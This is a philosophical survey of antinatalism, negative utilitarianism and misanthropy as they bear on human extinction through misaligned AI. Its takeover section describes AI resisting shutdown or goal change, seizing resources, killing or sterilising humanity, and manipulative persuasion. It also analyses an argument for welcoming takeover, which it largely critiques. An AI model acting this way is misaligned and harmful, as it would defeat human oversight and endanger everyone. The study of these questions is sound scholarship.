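# Misanthropy, antinatalism, negative utilitarianism and the prospect of human extinction by AI

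## What it means to welcome human extinction

Pro-extinctionism is the view that the world would be better if humanity no longer existed. People reach it for different reasons. Antinatalists hold that bringing new people, or new sentient beings, into existence is wrong or bad. If everyone acted on that belief, humanity would die out in a little over a century. Negative utilitarians hold that an act is right if and only if it minimizes total suffering, and there is no suffering if nobody exists. Philosophical misanthropes judge humanity as a whole to be morally bad, often because of what people do to animals and to each other. They need not hate anyone, and may even think that most human lives go fairly well for the people living them.

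Few philosophers are pro-extinctionists. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (2025), a response to the moral philosopher Jeff McMahan, states that "surely just a few" theorists consider extinction good. It calls their position antinatalism, though that word more often refers only to the view about procreation. The idea is old. Arthur Schopenhauer wrote in 1850 that it would have been better if the sun had produced no more life on the earth than on the moon, and two later German pessimists, Philipp Mainländer and Eduard von Hartmann, made the end of human life an aim.

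For them, human extinction was a remote prospect. Some researchers now think that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone, perhaps within the lifetime of people alive today. A pro-extinctionist who believes these researchers has to decide whether to welcome that prospect. The answer depends on what welcoming it involves, what would be better about a world without humans, and what such an AI would do.

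### Four attitudes

A person may judge that human extinction would be better than survival, hope for it, decline to help prevent it when she could, or bring it about. She can take one of these positions without taking the next, as similar cases in medicine show. A daughter can think that her father's death this week would be better than three more months of pain and still be unable to hope for it. She can hope for it and still call the doctor when he stops breathing. A family can agree to withhold treatment without agreeing to a lethal injection.

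Someone can judge that human extinction would be better and still have reason not to hope for it. In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the strongest reasons to keep the species going are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations, whose work would lose much of its point if nobody came after them. Impartial reasons, which count everybody's welfare equally, may favour a longer human history for a while, but Handfield expects them to favour an earlier end eventually. The people alive at that time could then have very strong reason to prefer that humanity go on, although ending it would be better all things considered. The argument doesn't rely on a pessimistic theory of value. It assumes only that sufficiently good lives make the world better and sufficiently wretched ones make it worse.

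A person can judge that an empty world would be best without believing that anyone should bring it about. Philosophers call a theory of which outcomes are better than others an axiology. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) assumes that axiology has some bearing on what people ought to do, but leaves open whether other things, such as rights or the wrongness of killing, also matter. Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes alone, so if an empty world is the best outcome and someone can produce it by killing everybody, their theory implies that the killing is right. Critics have pressed this implication against negative utilitarianism since the 1950s. Knutsson (2017) points out that their objection concerns the act of killing, and so differs from the complaint that negative utilitarians give suffering too much weight.

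A person can judge that an empty world would be best and still refuse to bring it about. In a later essay, Knutsson (2023) calls an empty world the best possible one, but says an advantage of his outlook is that it never implies anyone should do something clearly immoral. He is not a consequentialist, and he holds that an act that leads to the greatest sum of well-being may still be wrong, for instance because it is deceitful.

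Declining to prevent extinction is harder to classify, and with AI there is no sharp line between that and causing it. Someone who never thinks about AI safety has, in a weak sense, declined to prevent something. An engineer who knows of a dangerous flaw in a system and keeps quiet has gone much further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions that humans could also lose control because someone deliberately releases a highly autonomous system. Anyone who did that hoping to end humanity would share responsibility for what the system did next.

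### Better than what

One outcome can be better than another without being good. Knutsson, for example, thinks that nothing has positive value in itself, so adding people, pleasures or anything else to a barren planet never improves it. Roughly, the empty world scores zero, every world with suffering scores less, and no world scores more. Knutsson therefore ranks the empty world first, but adds, "I would not say that an empty world would be good." David Benatar, the best-known living antinatalist, goes further, since he counts the absence of pain as good even when nobody exists to enjoy it. Someone who shares Benatar's view could therefore welcome an empty world as good in at least one respect, while someone who shares Knutsson's could at most feel relief that things were no longer worse.

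Human extinction has to be compared with extinction at a later date rather than with humanity living for ever, because, as Handfield points out, the stars will eventually go out and no known physics allows the species to outlast them. Mogensen makes the comparison precise by considering possible worlds that share the entire actual past and differ in whether humans die out by some chosen date. Schopenhauer's wish that life had never begun is a separate matter, since nobody can now act on it.

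If some cause kills the last humans in a given year, the most similar world in which they survive that year may be one in which the same cause kills them a little later, after more misery. Compared with that world, extinction hardly ever makes much difference, for good or ill, so the useful comparison is with a world in which humanity gets past the danger and carries on. Pessimists and optimists disagree in their predictions of what that world would be like.

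It can also be unclear whether someone who welcomes human extinction is welcoming the end of humanity alone or of all sentient life. Mogensen gives the example of a bioengineered pandemic, which could kill every human but would be unlikely to wipe out distantly related animals, because pathogens spread less easily between species that are less closely related. A misanthrope who objects to what humans do to animals may welcome that result. The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor wrote in 1981 that the rest of the living world would most likely greet the disappearance of humans with a hearty "Good riddance!" Benatar, by contrast, thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life of any kind. People concerned with total suffering have reason to agree with him, since human extinction would end animal farming but not the suffering of wild animals. Knutsson thinks the lives of wild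 animals are generally poor too, partly because so many species produce large numbers of offspring, most of which die young.

It is also not obvious who counts as human. If every biological human died and billions of computer copies of human minds lived on, with much the same memories and characters, many people would hesitate to call it extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. On that definition, if an AI killed and replaced the entire species, humanity would not have gone extinct, because the AI would itself be humanity. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper, ties the choice of definition to what people value in human beings and want to preserve. For extinction in the near future, most of these definitions coincide, and it is usually enough to define extinction as the end of *Homo sapiens*. AI still complicates matters, because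 an AI that ended *Homo sapiens* could leave behind new minds whose welfare counts.

### Three positions on human extinction

How humanity ends also matters. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, separates going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the state that follows. This resembles the difference between dying and being dead. A person may dread a painful death but feel nothing about no longer existing, or the reverse. Humanity could go extinct through a week of slaughter, which Benatar calls killing-extinction, or over a century in which people freely stop having children, which he calls dying-extinction.

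In other work from the same year, Torres classifies opinions about extinction by how people judge the state of the world after humans are gone. Nearly everyone, including most pro-extinctionists, accepts what Torres calls the consensus view, that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will.

Those who hold an equivalence view think that extinction is bad only insofar as the process of going extinct is bad. They argue that once the last person has died, nobody remains to be harmed by humanity's absence. On this view, if people freely chose to have no more children and nobody suffered from it, extinction would not be bad at all.

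Those who hold a further-loss view also count the loss of everything that would have followed. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because killing the last one per cent also eliminates the entire human future. Some theorists think the loss consists of the happy lives that nobody will live, while others point to art and science, or to projects that many generations have worked on and none will finish. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, said that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", although no single person who abstains does anything wrong.

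Pro-extinctionists also consider what follows the last death, and they see it as an improvement. The disagreement can be shown on a graph of how bad the situation becomes as a catastrophe kills more and more people over a week. Everyone, apart from a few on the fringe, agrees that the line rises with the number of dead. At the last death, it levels off for the equivalence theorist, jumps for the further-loss theorist, and turns down for the pro-extinctionist.

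A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might end humanity by force or persuasion.

| Position | The AI kills everyone | The AI persuades everyone to stop having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and the early deaths | Not bad, if the persuasion is honest and nobody suffers for it |
| Further-loss | Very bad for the same reasons, and worse because of the lost future | Very bad, though nobody dies early |
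| Pro-extinctionist | Very bad while it happens; the state afterwards is better than continued human existence | Better than survival, with little to regret on the way |

Killing everyone instantly and without pain or warning is a harder case. A follower of Epicurus, who taught that death is nothing to the one who dies, could find little to object to in the process. On the more widely accepted account, death harms people by depriving them of the life they would otherwise have had, so more than eight billion painless deaths would still be a disaster. A slower end would be horrible in another way, because people could not take comfort, as they do in ordinary catastrophes, from the thought that others will carry on.

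A typical pro-extinctionist would think that a massacre by machines should be prevented, but also that the world would be better once it was over. One exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, a radical environmentalist group that has called for exterminating humanity with engineered pathogens. Almost nobody else who thinks humanity should end has endorsed murder as the means.

### Misaligned AI takeover

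An AI system is aligned with its developers if it reliably pursues the objectives they intend, and misaligned if it pursues others. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) distinguish misalignment from loss of control, which they define as occurring when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but a misaligned one may too if the safeguards around it are strong enough. In a misaligned AI takeover, the safeguards fail and AI systems with goals their developers did not intend gain lasting control over the future, whether or not humans survive.

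An AI could cause human extinction without hating people. Suppose training leaves a system with the goal of proving as many theorems as possible. It will prove more if it has more computers and electricity, fewer if someone changes its goal, and none if someone switches it off. Much the same is true of almost any other goal, so a system that is good enough at pursuing one will tend to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. Humans might interfere with such a system, and they use land and energy that it could use. Nothing in its goal protects them unless the goal gives weight to their lives.

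Takeover is narrower than loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if the disruption is large enough. For example, a society whose power grids and markets had broken down might have nobody in charge.

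*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says in a footnote that scenarios in which nobody can regain control of an AI will not always lead to extinction, and that some end in the complete marginalisation of humanity for an indefinite time. An AI might keep people alive because they are useful, because its goal happens to involve them, or because killing them is not worth the effort. Extinction could also happen without a takeover, if an AI released a lethal pathogen and then stopped working when the power stations shut down. A takeover that killed every human might spare other animals, kill them too, or create new minds capable of suffering.

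Experts disagree about how likely this is, but official bodies take it seriously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says that some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report found early signs of the relevant capabilities in the systems then available, but at levels too low for loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that require assessment. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. The evidence points towards the risk but comes largely from artificial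 tests.

### The argument in four premises

The case for welcoming such a takeover needs more than a low opinion of human life. Set out in full, it runs:

1. The value premise: a world without humans would be better than one in which humanity continues.
2. The outcome premise: a misaligned AI takeover would bring that world about.
3. The means premise: the way there is morally acceptable.
4. The alternatives premise: nothing else available is better.

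Conclusion: people should welcome a misaligned AI takeover.

Antinatalism, negative utilitarianism and misanthropy are at most arguments for the value premise. Someone can fully accept that premise and still reject the conclusion, because the premise only ranks two states of the world. It does not establish whether an AI takeover would lead to the better one, how much harm the takeover would do, or what the alternatives are.

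The outcome premise is a bet on what an unknown system with unknown goals would do. If the takeover left humans alive and powerless, the pro-extinctionist would have gained nothing. Even the death of every human might not be enough, since the resulting world must also be better for the reason the pro-extinctionist gave. For example, someone who wanted humanity gone so that suffering would stop would have no reason to welcome extinction if other creatures continued to suffer.

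How much the means premise demands depends on the attitude and the moral theory behind it. Anyone who accepts the consensus view must account for the killing of billions of people, and helping to cause it requires a far stronger justification than judging from a distance that the world would be better afterwards. Strict negative utilitarians have less to justify, because in their theory a killing counts against an act only through the suffering it causes. Their case must rest almost entirely on the outcome and the alternatives.

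Those alternatives are easy to overlook because the value premise covers only two possibilities, that humanity goes extinct or that it continues. A person who thinks extinction is better than the present course may think it even better for people to die out peacefully by having no more children, or to survive and learn to do much less harm.

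## Antinatalism and the difference between dying out and being killed

In *Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar (2006) argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm, that having children is always wrong, and that it would be better if humanity died out by no longer having children. He does not think anyone should kill people to bring about extinction. Other philosophers have argued against having children on different grounds, for instance that nobody can consent to being born, or that every birth carries the risk of a very bad life. Benatar's reasons have drawn the most criticism and lead most directly to a view about extinction.

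He has two main arguments. One would apply even to a life that contained a single pinprick, and the other holds that real lives contain far worse. (He also has a misanthropic argument, which concerns the harm people do rather than the harm they suffer.)

### The asymmetry between pain and pleasure

Benatar begins with four claims, in which pain and pleasure stand for harms and benefits of every kind:

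1. The presence of pain is bad.
2. The presence of pleasure is good.
3. The absence of pain is good, even if nobody enjoys that good.
4. The absence of pleasure is not bad, unless somebody exists who misses out on it.

He then compares a world in which some person, X, exists with a world in which X never does.

| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

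In the row for pain, never existing is plainly better. In the row for pleasure, Benatar argues that existing is no better than never existing, even though "good" sounds like an improvement on "not bad". He imagines one man who often falls ill but recovers quickly, and another who never falls ill and lacks the capacity for quick recovery. That capacity is good for the first man, but the second is no worse off without it. Similarly, pleasure is good for people who exist, but those who never exist are no worse off without it. Benatar concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage, so a life with any pain in it is worse than no life.

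Benatar supports the third and fourth claims by arguing that they explain four common judgements, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* sets out. Most people think there is a strong duty not to create a child who will suffer terribly, but no duty to create a happy one. It is odd to have a child for the child's sake, but not odd to refrain for the child's sake. Parents can regret, for a child's sake, that they had it, but nobody can regret, for a child's sake, that it never existed. And people feel sad about suffering on a distant island, but not about the happiness missing from an uninhabited one.

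Thaddeus Metz proposes a different table, in which the absence of pain is merely "not bad" and the absence of pleasure merely "not good". Neither existing nor never existing is then automatically better, and whether a life is worth starting depends on how much pleasure and pain it will contain. Metz prefers this version partly because symmetrical explanations are simpler, other things being equal. David DeGrazia thinks the common judgements about duty arise instead because people have much stronger duties not to harm than to benefit. If the freedom to decide whether to have children also matters, this explains why nobody has a duty to create happy people.

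Jeff McMahan goes further and holds that the absence of good lives can make an outcome worse. He uses a case from Jonathan Glover in which everybody takes a pill that makes them as well off as possible but infertile. In the version in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, the pill raises everyone alive from a welfare level of 8 to 10, and many more future people, who would have lived at level 10, never exist. McMahan thinks taking the pill makes things worse. Since everyone who ever lives is better off for it, he attributes the badness to the absence of those future lives.

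*Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* agrees with McMahan that merely possible people matter morally, but not that all their losses do. It defends the principle that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. People who never exist because of the pill suffer no loss that counts in this way. This is close to Benatar's fourth claim, yet the paper finds it highly implausible that creating a happy child makes the world worse. A person can therefore accept that absent pleasure is not bad and still reject antinatalism. Benatar also needs his third claim, that absent pain is positively good, and he needs that good to outweigh whatever is good in a life.

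Benatar replies that Metz's "not bad" is too weak. If a couple decide not to conceive a child who would have lived in agony, he argues, the absence of that agony is good, not merely neutral. He also answers those who say that absent pleasure is bad: people would then have to regret, for each possible happy person's sake, that the person was never created.

Elizabeth Harman's objection is harder to answer. She argues that Benatar confuses what is good for the world with what is good for a person. The absence of agony may make the world better, but if nobody exists, it isn't better for anyone, so it doesn't support his conclusion that coming into existence harms the person who comes into existence. Benatar answers that the absence of pain is good when judged by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed. It is unclear why those interests would make the absence of pain good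 without also making the absence of pleasure bad. Draper, in *Benatar and Beyond*, grants Benatar the asymmetry but denies that it shows it is better never to have been.

Benatar accepts that the asymmetry alone does not establish antinatalism. It would show at most that every life involves some harm, and a very small harm might be a poor reason not to have a child. The amount of harm depends on what lives are like.

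### The quality of human lives

Benatar writes that "even the best lives are very bad." He lists hunger, thirst, tiredness, itches, headaches and minor illnesses, which recur throughout life, as well as frustration, grief, anxiety, serious disease and death. Most people would accept this list and still say their own lives go well.

Benatar thinks people overestimate how good their lives are, and he gives three psychological reasons. People remember good experiences more readily than bad ones and expect the future to go better than it does, a tendency psychologists call the Pollyanna principle. They adapt to misfortune by lowering their expectations. And they judge their lives by comparing them with other people's, so they overlook the troubles that everyone shares. As evidence, he cites findings that most people believe they are better off than the average person, and that poor people rate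 their happiness much as rich people do. He argues that lives are worse than people think on each of the main theories of well-being, whether it consists in pleasant experience, getting what one wants, or having things such as knowledge and friendship.

DeGrazia replies that the gladness so many people feel to be alive is evidence that their lives are good. Harman points out that tiredness and hunger are real but small harms, which loving relationships can easily outweigh. The biases also give Benatar's argument too little support, because they suggest that people rate their lives too highly but not by how much. Someone who rates her life at eight out of ten when the true figure is six is mistaken but still has a good life. Adaptation may not even involve a mistake, since the contentment a person regains after getting used to a disability is real.

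Benatar concedes part of this in later work, where he says that thinking one's life is better than it is can make it somewhat better, though not usually as good as one thinks. He also argues that nobody would inflict the harms of an ordinary life on a person who already exists for the sake of its benefits. But parents do something similar on a smaller scale when they push a child through years of demanding musical or athletic training that doesn't protect the child from any greater harm. His better reply is that even if some lives go well, prospective parents cannot know that their child's will, and the child suffers if they are wrong.

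Some other antinatalists find neither argument persuasive. In *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, Häyry and Sukenick (2024) call the argument from the quality of life "unconvincing" and the asymmetry "incomprehensible". They argue instead that parents can give a child's life a near-universal sort of meaning only by raising the child to value reproduction before the child is able to decide for itself. In their view, parents who do this corrupt themselves morally.

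### Dying out

Antinatalists disagree about whether human extinction is a reason for their view, an acceptable consequence of it, or an awkward implication. Gerald Harrison, who thinks procreation is always wrong because it always creates a victim of suffering, admits that a world with no new lives would be bad, although not bad for anyone. Julio Cabrera argues that parents treat their children as mere means, and that people have a duty not to do this whatever the consequences for the species. Lawrence Anton, an antinatalist vlogger, wants a movement against procreation that doesn't have extinction as its goal.

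Häyry and Sukenick doubt that most antinatalists can separate the two. They consider the doctrine of double effect, a Catholic principle that sometimes permits an act with a bad result if the person acting does not intend that result. Someone who objects to childbearing because it injures women could consistently hope that humanity survives, and could invest in artificial wombs. Someone who objects because future lives will be bad could not consistently hope for this, since any humans who survived would be living those lives.

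Benatar openly favours extinction, and would prefer it sooner rather than later, because more suffering will occur the longer sentient life continues. He does not conclude that people should die now, because he distinguishes a life worth starting from a life worth continuing. He argues that a person who doesn't exist has no interest in being created, so even modest harms count decisively against creating her. Once she exists, she usually has a strong interest in continuing to live, which only very serious harms can outweigh. Many people would think it right to abort a foetus that will have no legs, but would not kill themselves if they lost their own legs at thirty. Benatar also compares life to a film that is bad enough to make viewers wish they had stayed at home, but not bad enough to make them walk out.

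This is why killing-extinction and dying-extinction differ so much for him, although both end in the same empty world. He thinks that death is bad for the one who dies, and that dying earlier than necessary is worse. Killing-extinction therefore inflicts a further harm on everyone alive.

Dying-extinction would also harm people. If all births stopped at once, the youngest people alive would eventually grow old with nobody to produce their food, run their hospitals or care for them. Benatar accepts that the final people would suffer a great deal unless the end came quickly. He therefore considers phased extinction, in which the population shrinks over several generations and some people have children so that fewer will face the end without help.

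Benatar himself counts each of those births as a serious harm, so phasing also harms people. Suppose eight billion people have four billion children, and every later generation also halves. It takes thirteen generations to get below one million people, and almost eight billion more people are born along the way. If each generation is instead a tenth the size of the one before, four generations are enough and fewer than 900 million people are born, but each worker has about ten older people to support. In both cases there is still a last generation, though a much smaller one. The new births can be justified only if sparing billions of existing people from being the last generation outweighs the harm to those who are born.

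Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) objects that Benatar treats the final people as a single block, when people have very unequal access to the essentials of life. This is a fair criticism of the plan, since a rich country might stockpile food and medicine for its last old people while a poor one could not. But a hard old age is not as bad as a violent death at twenty, so the criticism does not show that dying-extinction is as bad as killing-extinction.

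### Whether antinatalism implies that death is better

The distinction between dying out and being killed depends on death being bad for the people who die. Pro-mortalists deny that death is usually bad for them and hold that it would be better for people who already exist to stop existing. Several philosophers argue that Benatar's premises commit him to this view, though they mostly present this as a problem for his theory rather than as advice.

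In *Better No Longer to Be*, McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett (2012) assume for the sake of argument that Benatar's case for antinatalism succeeds, although they disagree with each other about whether it does. If the absence of pain is good even when nobody enjoys it, and the absence of pleasure is bad only when somebody misses it, then death seems to have the same advantage as never existing. Benatar could object that only coming into existence is a harm, not existence itself. They reply that a person who says that nobody should start smoking, that everyone should stop, and that more smoking means more harm must think that smoking itself is harmful, not just starting.

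But a smoker who stops loses little, whereas a person who dies may lose everything. McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett answer this with Epicurus' argument that death is harmless because it has not come while we exist, and we no longer exist when it comes. Benatar replies that Epicurus' view implies that murder doesn't harm its victim, which is even harder to believe than antinatalism. Wrongly acting on Epicurus' view would also be more dangerous than wrongly acting on antinatalism, he argues, since people who kill because of it will have done terrible harm, while people who mistakenly have no children will have harmed nobody. He adds that if death cannot harm people, it cannot benefit them either.

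McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett reply that Benatar himself warns against trusting intuition, and that the danger of believing something does not affect whether it is true. They add that, on his third claim, the absence of pain can be good without benefiting anyone. They are right that the danger of a belief does not change what follows from the premises, but this matters less to someone deciding what to do. Anyone thinking of killing because of a philosophical argument should consider the chance that the argument is wrong.

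McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett then consider people's interest in going on living. From Benatar's claim that most people overrate their lives, they conclude that this interest is usually irrational, even if acting on it is not immoral. Benatar had already allowed that the desire to live might be irrational, but still thought it should be decisive.

In *The Human Predicament* (2017), Benatar gives two reasons why death is bad. It deprives people of the good things they would otherwise have had, and it annihilates them, which is bad in addition to anything they miss. He compares annihilating a person to destroying a revered painting that has decayed beyond repair. Destroying the painting may be better than leaving it as it is, but something of value is still lost.

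In *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, Leak (2026) accepts both reasons but argues that they don't help. Whether death deprives someone overall depends on what the rest of her life would have been like. If death counts as zero and her remaining years would be worth 100 units, dying is bad for her. If they would be worth minus 100, dying spares her something worse. Benatar says that for every charmed life there are millions of wretched ones, so by his account death should spare most people something worse. A cheerful outlook could make a slightly bad life worth continuing, say by adding 30 units to a life worth minus 20, but Benatar describes most lives as much worse than that.

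Benatar counts annihilation as a further reason against dying. He supports this with Frances Kamm's case of Limbo Man, who would rather spend part of his life in a coma than have it end sooner, although the coma adds nothing good to it. Limbo Man seems to want only to put off the end. Leak answers that he would sensibly give up the coma for a shorter life with slightly more good in it. This reply is strong because everyone dies eventually, so annihilation can count against dying today only as much as postponing it matters, and Limbo Man's willingness to make that trade suggests that it matters rather little. Sullivan-Bissett, in *Better to Return Whence We Came*, also concludes that Benatar's picture of the human predicament makes death better for most people.

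The easiest way out of this difficulty is to hold that most people's remaining years are worth having. Someone who believes this can agree with Benatar that death deprives people of something, but must give up much of his case against having children. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more sympathetic assessment of his position, on which it is doubtful that any of the main arguments for antinatalism entail pro-mortalism. On the argument from consent, for example, a person may have a complaint about having been created and still have excellent reasons to stay alive.

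Even if the critics are right, they have not shown that anyone may kill other people. Their conclusion is about what would be good for a person or rational for her to choose, and she may refuse something that would be good for her. McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett grant that it is not immoral to go on living. If a person's interest in living is strong enough to free her from any duty to die, it also counts against someone else killing her.

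Häyry devised a thought experiment that separates the badness of death from the question of births. The last human is dying and has a healthy guinea pig, Marzipan, the last of her kind. Without care, Marzipan will eventually be miserable, and her owner could kill her painlessly first. Häyry expected Benatar to approve. Benatar said that killing her would be right if she were already suffering unspeakably, but the normal life still ahead of her made the decision harder, because she had an interest in living it. If a guinea pig's interest in a few more good months can make that decision harder, a human's interest in several decades should count for far more.

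Benatar's view needs a separate limit on what people may do to each other, even for a better outcome, because his ranking of outcomes does not rule out killing. Killing everyone alive would cause more than eight billion early deaths, but it would also prevent every later human birth, and each of those births would lead to another death. If people would otherwise go on having children for long enough, the harm prevented would exceed the harm done, at least by Benatar's reckoning. He tries not to tie his arguments to any one moral theory, so a reader who accepts his account of harm and judges acts only by their results could conclude, unlike him, that killing everyone would be justified.

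### Three ways an AI could end humanity

Suppose first that a misaligned AI kills everyone. On Benatar's view, this killing-extinction would be wrong even if the deaths were quick or painless, because death would still deprive its victims of future goods and annihilate them. Like other pro-extinctionists, he could still prefer the empty world afterwards, and could even judge that a history ending in the massacre contained less harm than one with thousands more years of births. But neither judgement would permit anyone to help the AI, and the victims' interest in living would give everyone else a reason to stop it.

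An AI that painlessly sterilised everyone without their consent would kill nobody. People would live out their lives and the species would die out, so this would be dying-extinction in Benatar's sense. It would still be an assault on billions of people, many of whom want children. Benatar thinks that contraception and early abortion are morally required, but he says that the law should not make contraception or abortion mandatory. He has at least as much reason to oppose an AI that permanently takes away the choice to have children as he has to oppose such a law.

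Sterilisation would also stop all births at once, so the last generation would be as large as possible. A capable AI could spare them the worst by farming, nursing and keeping the power on until the last person died, but a misaligned one might have no reason to do so. Häyry, discussing a similar choice between imaginary buttons, says he would probably press one that made humanity vanish at once, but not one that made everybody infertile, because the slower end would allow pointless suffering. He insists that the buttons have no implications for real life, where he supports only voluntary extinction.

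If an AI persuaded everyone to stop having children, the result would be dying-extinction by choice. Benatar would have little to object to if the arguments were honest and people were free to reject them, apart from the hardship of the last generation. Häyry, too, accepts rational persuasion and rules out manipulation. The difference could be hard to establish with a system that knew far more than its audience and could tailor its arguments to each person. (An AI might also argue for antinatalism because it had sincerely concluded that antinatalism was true.)

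Humanity would die out voluntarily only if almost everybody were persuaded to stop having children. Häyry and Sukenick report that David Pearce, a negative utilitarian who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, thinks voluntary human extinction is sociologically impossible. If one person in a thousand refused, eight million people would remain, and their children would grow up among those who had most wanted children. An AI whose goal required a planet without humans would then have to wait, give up or use force.

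### Antinatalism for all sentient life

Benatar's arguments extend to any being that can feel pain, since any such being can be worse off for having come into existence. Van Niekerk (2022), in *Can human extinction be morally desirable?*, takes him to hold that the extinction of all sentient life is desirable, and disputes the claim. Benatar is more cautious about what to do. Asked about wild animals, he said that if antinatalism means that creating sentient beings is wrong, it usually cannot apply to animals, because they are not moral agents. If it means that coming into existence has negative value, he said, it would be better if they did not breed, and there is some reason to stop them from breeding unless other considerations outweigh it. Häyry argues that these and other caveats keep Benatar's theory from being the radical view about all sentient beings that it seems to be.

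Häyry and Sukenick classify antinatalists by whose reproduction they oppose. Anthropocentric antinatalists oppose only human reproduction. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded by Les Knight in 1991, for example, wants people to stop breeding so that other species can flourish. Sentiocentric antinatalists oppose the creation of any being that can suffer, including a sentient machine. Some policies discourage births only among the poor, or among people with unwanted genes. Häyry and Sukenick call these selective pronatalism rather than antinatalism, because they encourage other people to have children.

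Efilism is the still broader view that life itself has negative value and that all of it should end. The name comes from "life" spelled backwards. The view grew out of the videos of a YouTuber called Inmendham and became a distinct branch of antinatalism around 2011. Most efilist arguments are about suffering, but efilists want plant and bacterial life to end too, since sentient creatures might evolve from it again. A sentiocentric antinatalist could leave bacteria alone unless that danger seemed serious.

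Häyry and Sukenick both accept voluntary human extinction and oppose breeding animals for food, but they disagree about wildlife extinction. Häyry does not advocate it. He doubts that people know enough to reduce wild animals' suffering, and does not want to impose human purposes on them. Sukenick, an antinatalist activist, favours it because wild animals would otherwise keep suffering after humans had gone. Karim Akerma, a German antinatalist, advocates sterilising animals in the wild. Benatar has called such ambitions hubris, since the human record gives little reason to think that people are good at reducing suffering.

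Force becomes harder to avoid when antinatalism extends to other animals. Deer can't agree to have no children, as people can, so anyone who wants deer to die out has to sterilise or kill them. Patricia MacCormack, a philosopher who wants humans to disappear for the sake of other animals, rejects the efilists' plan to end all life, but even she would sterilise every farmed animal before the last humans died. That is still very far from killing people, and both she and Häyry hold, without exception, that human extinction must be voluntary.

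For an efilist, an AI takeover that killed only humans could be worse than no takeover, because it would remove the only species that might one day stop wild animals from suffering and breeding. An AI that replaced people with sentient machines would create new victims, on both the efilist and the sentiocentric view.

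## Negative utilitarianism and the duty to destroy the world

Benatar objects to killing everyone because death harms the person who dies. Strict negative utilitarians cannot make this objection, because in their theory only suffering counts, and nobody would suffer if everyone died at once and without pain. Many philosophers have concluded that, under this theory, anyone with the means to kill everyone would have a duty to do so, and this has become the most common argument against it.

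Utilitarians judge an act by the well-being that results from it, compared with what the person could have done instead. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, compares two forms of utilitarianism that differ only in what they add up:

- Traditional utilitarianism: an act is right if and only if no other available act would result in a greater sum of well-being, which is positive well-being minus negative well-being.
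- Negative utilitarianism: an act is right if and only if no other available act would result in a smaller sum of negative well-being.

Positive well-being is roughly happiness, and negative well-being is roughly suffering. A traditional utilitarian can accept some suffering for the sake of enough happiness, but a negative utilitarian cannot. Negative utilitarians value happiness only as a means of reducing suffering, for instance because happier people tend to suffer less.

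### Strict, lexical and weighted versions

In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Toby Ord argues against four versions of the theory. The strict version, absolute negative utilitarianism, counts only suffering. Ord imagines a utopia full of love and joy that is about to decline until its only pleasures are muzak and potatoes. One person can prevent the decline. Since nobody suffers either way, absolute negative utilitarianism gives her no reason to prevent it.

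In the lexical version, happiness also counts, but only to break ties between outcomes with equal suffering, just as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only when the first letters match. A lexical negative utilitarian would save the utopia, but she would have to let it be destroyed if saving it meant that one inhabitant would prick a thumb on a thorn.

The lexical-threshold version avoids this result. It holds that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering at or above some threshold, while enough happiness can outweigh anything milder. Ord objects that the threshold has to fall somewhere in a series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. If each pain is only finitely many times worse than the next, then the agony is only finitely many times worse than the pinprick, and enough happiness should outweigh it. To keep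 the threshold, one must hold either that a barely noticeable difference can make suffering infinitely worse or that happiness eventually has no more value to add. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *against negative utilitarianism*, quotes a suggestion by Knutsson, in line with the second option, that each further amount of happiness might add less value than the last. If the total then approached a ceiling, bad enough suffering could exceed it without any jump in the scale of pain.

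In the weighted version, which Ord calls weak, suffering counts for more than happiness, at some exchange rate. He doubts that this means anything until someone specifies the units. The natural unit is how much an experience adds to or takes from a person's own well-being, but then the theory can forbid what is good for everybody. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. If suffering counts three times as much, the trade scores 10 − 15 = −5, so under the theory it is wrong to let people make it. Ord makes this objection, that the theory can leave everyone worse off, to all four versions.

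### From Hedenius to Ord

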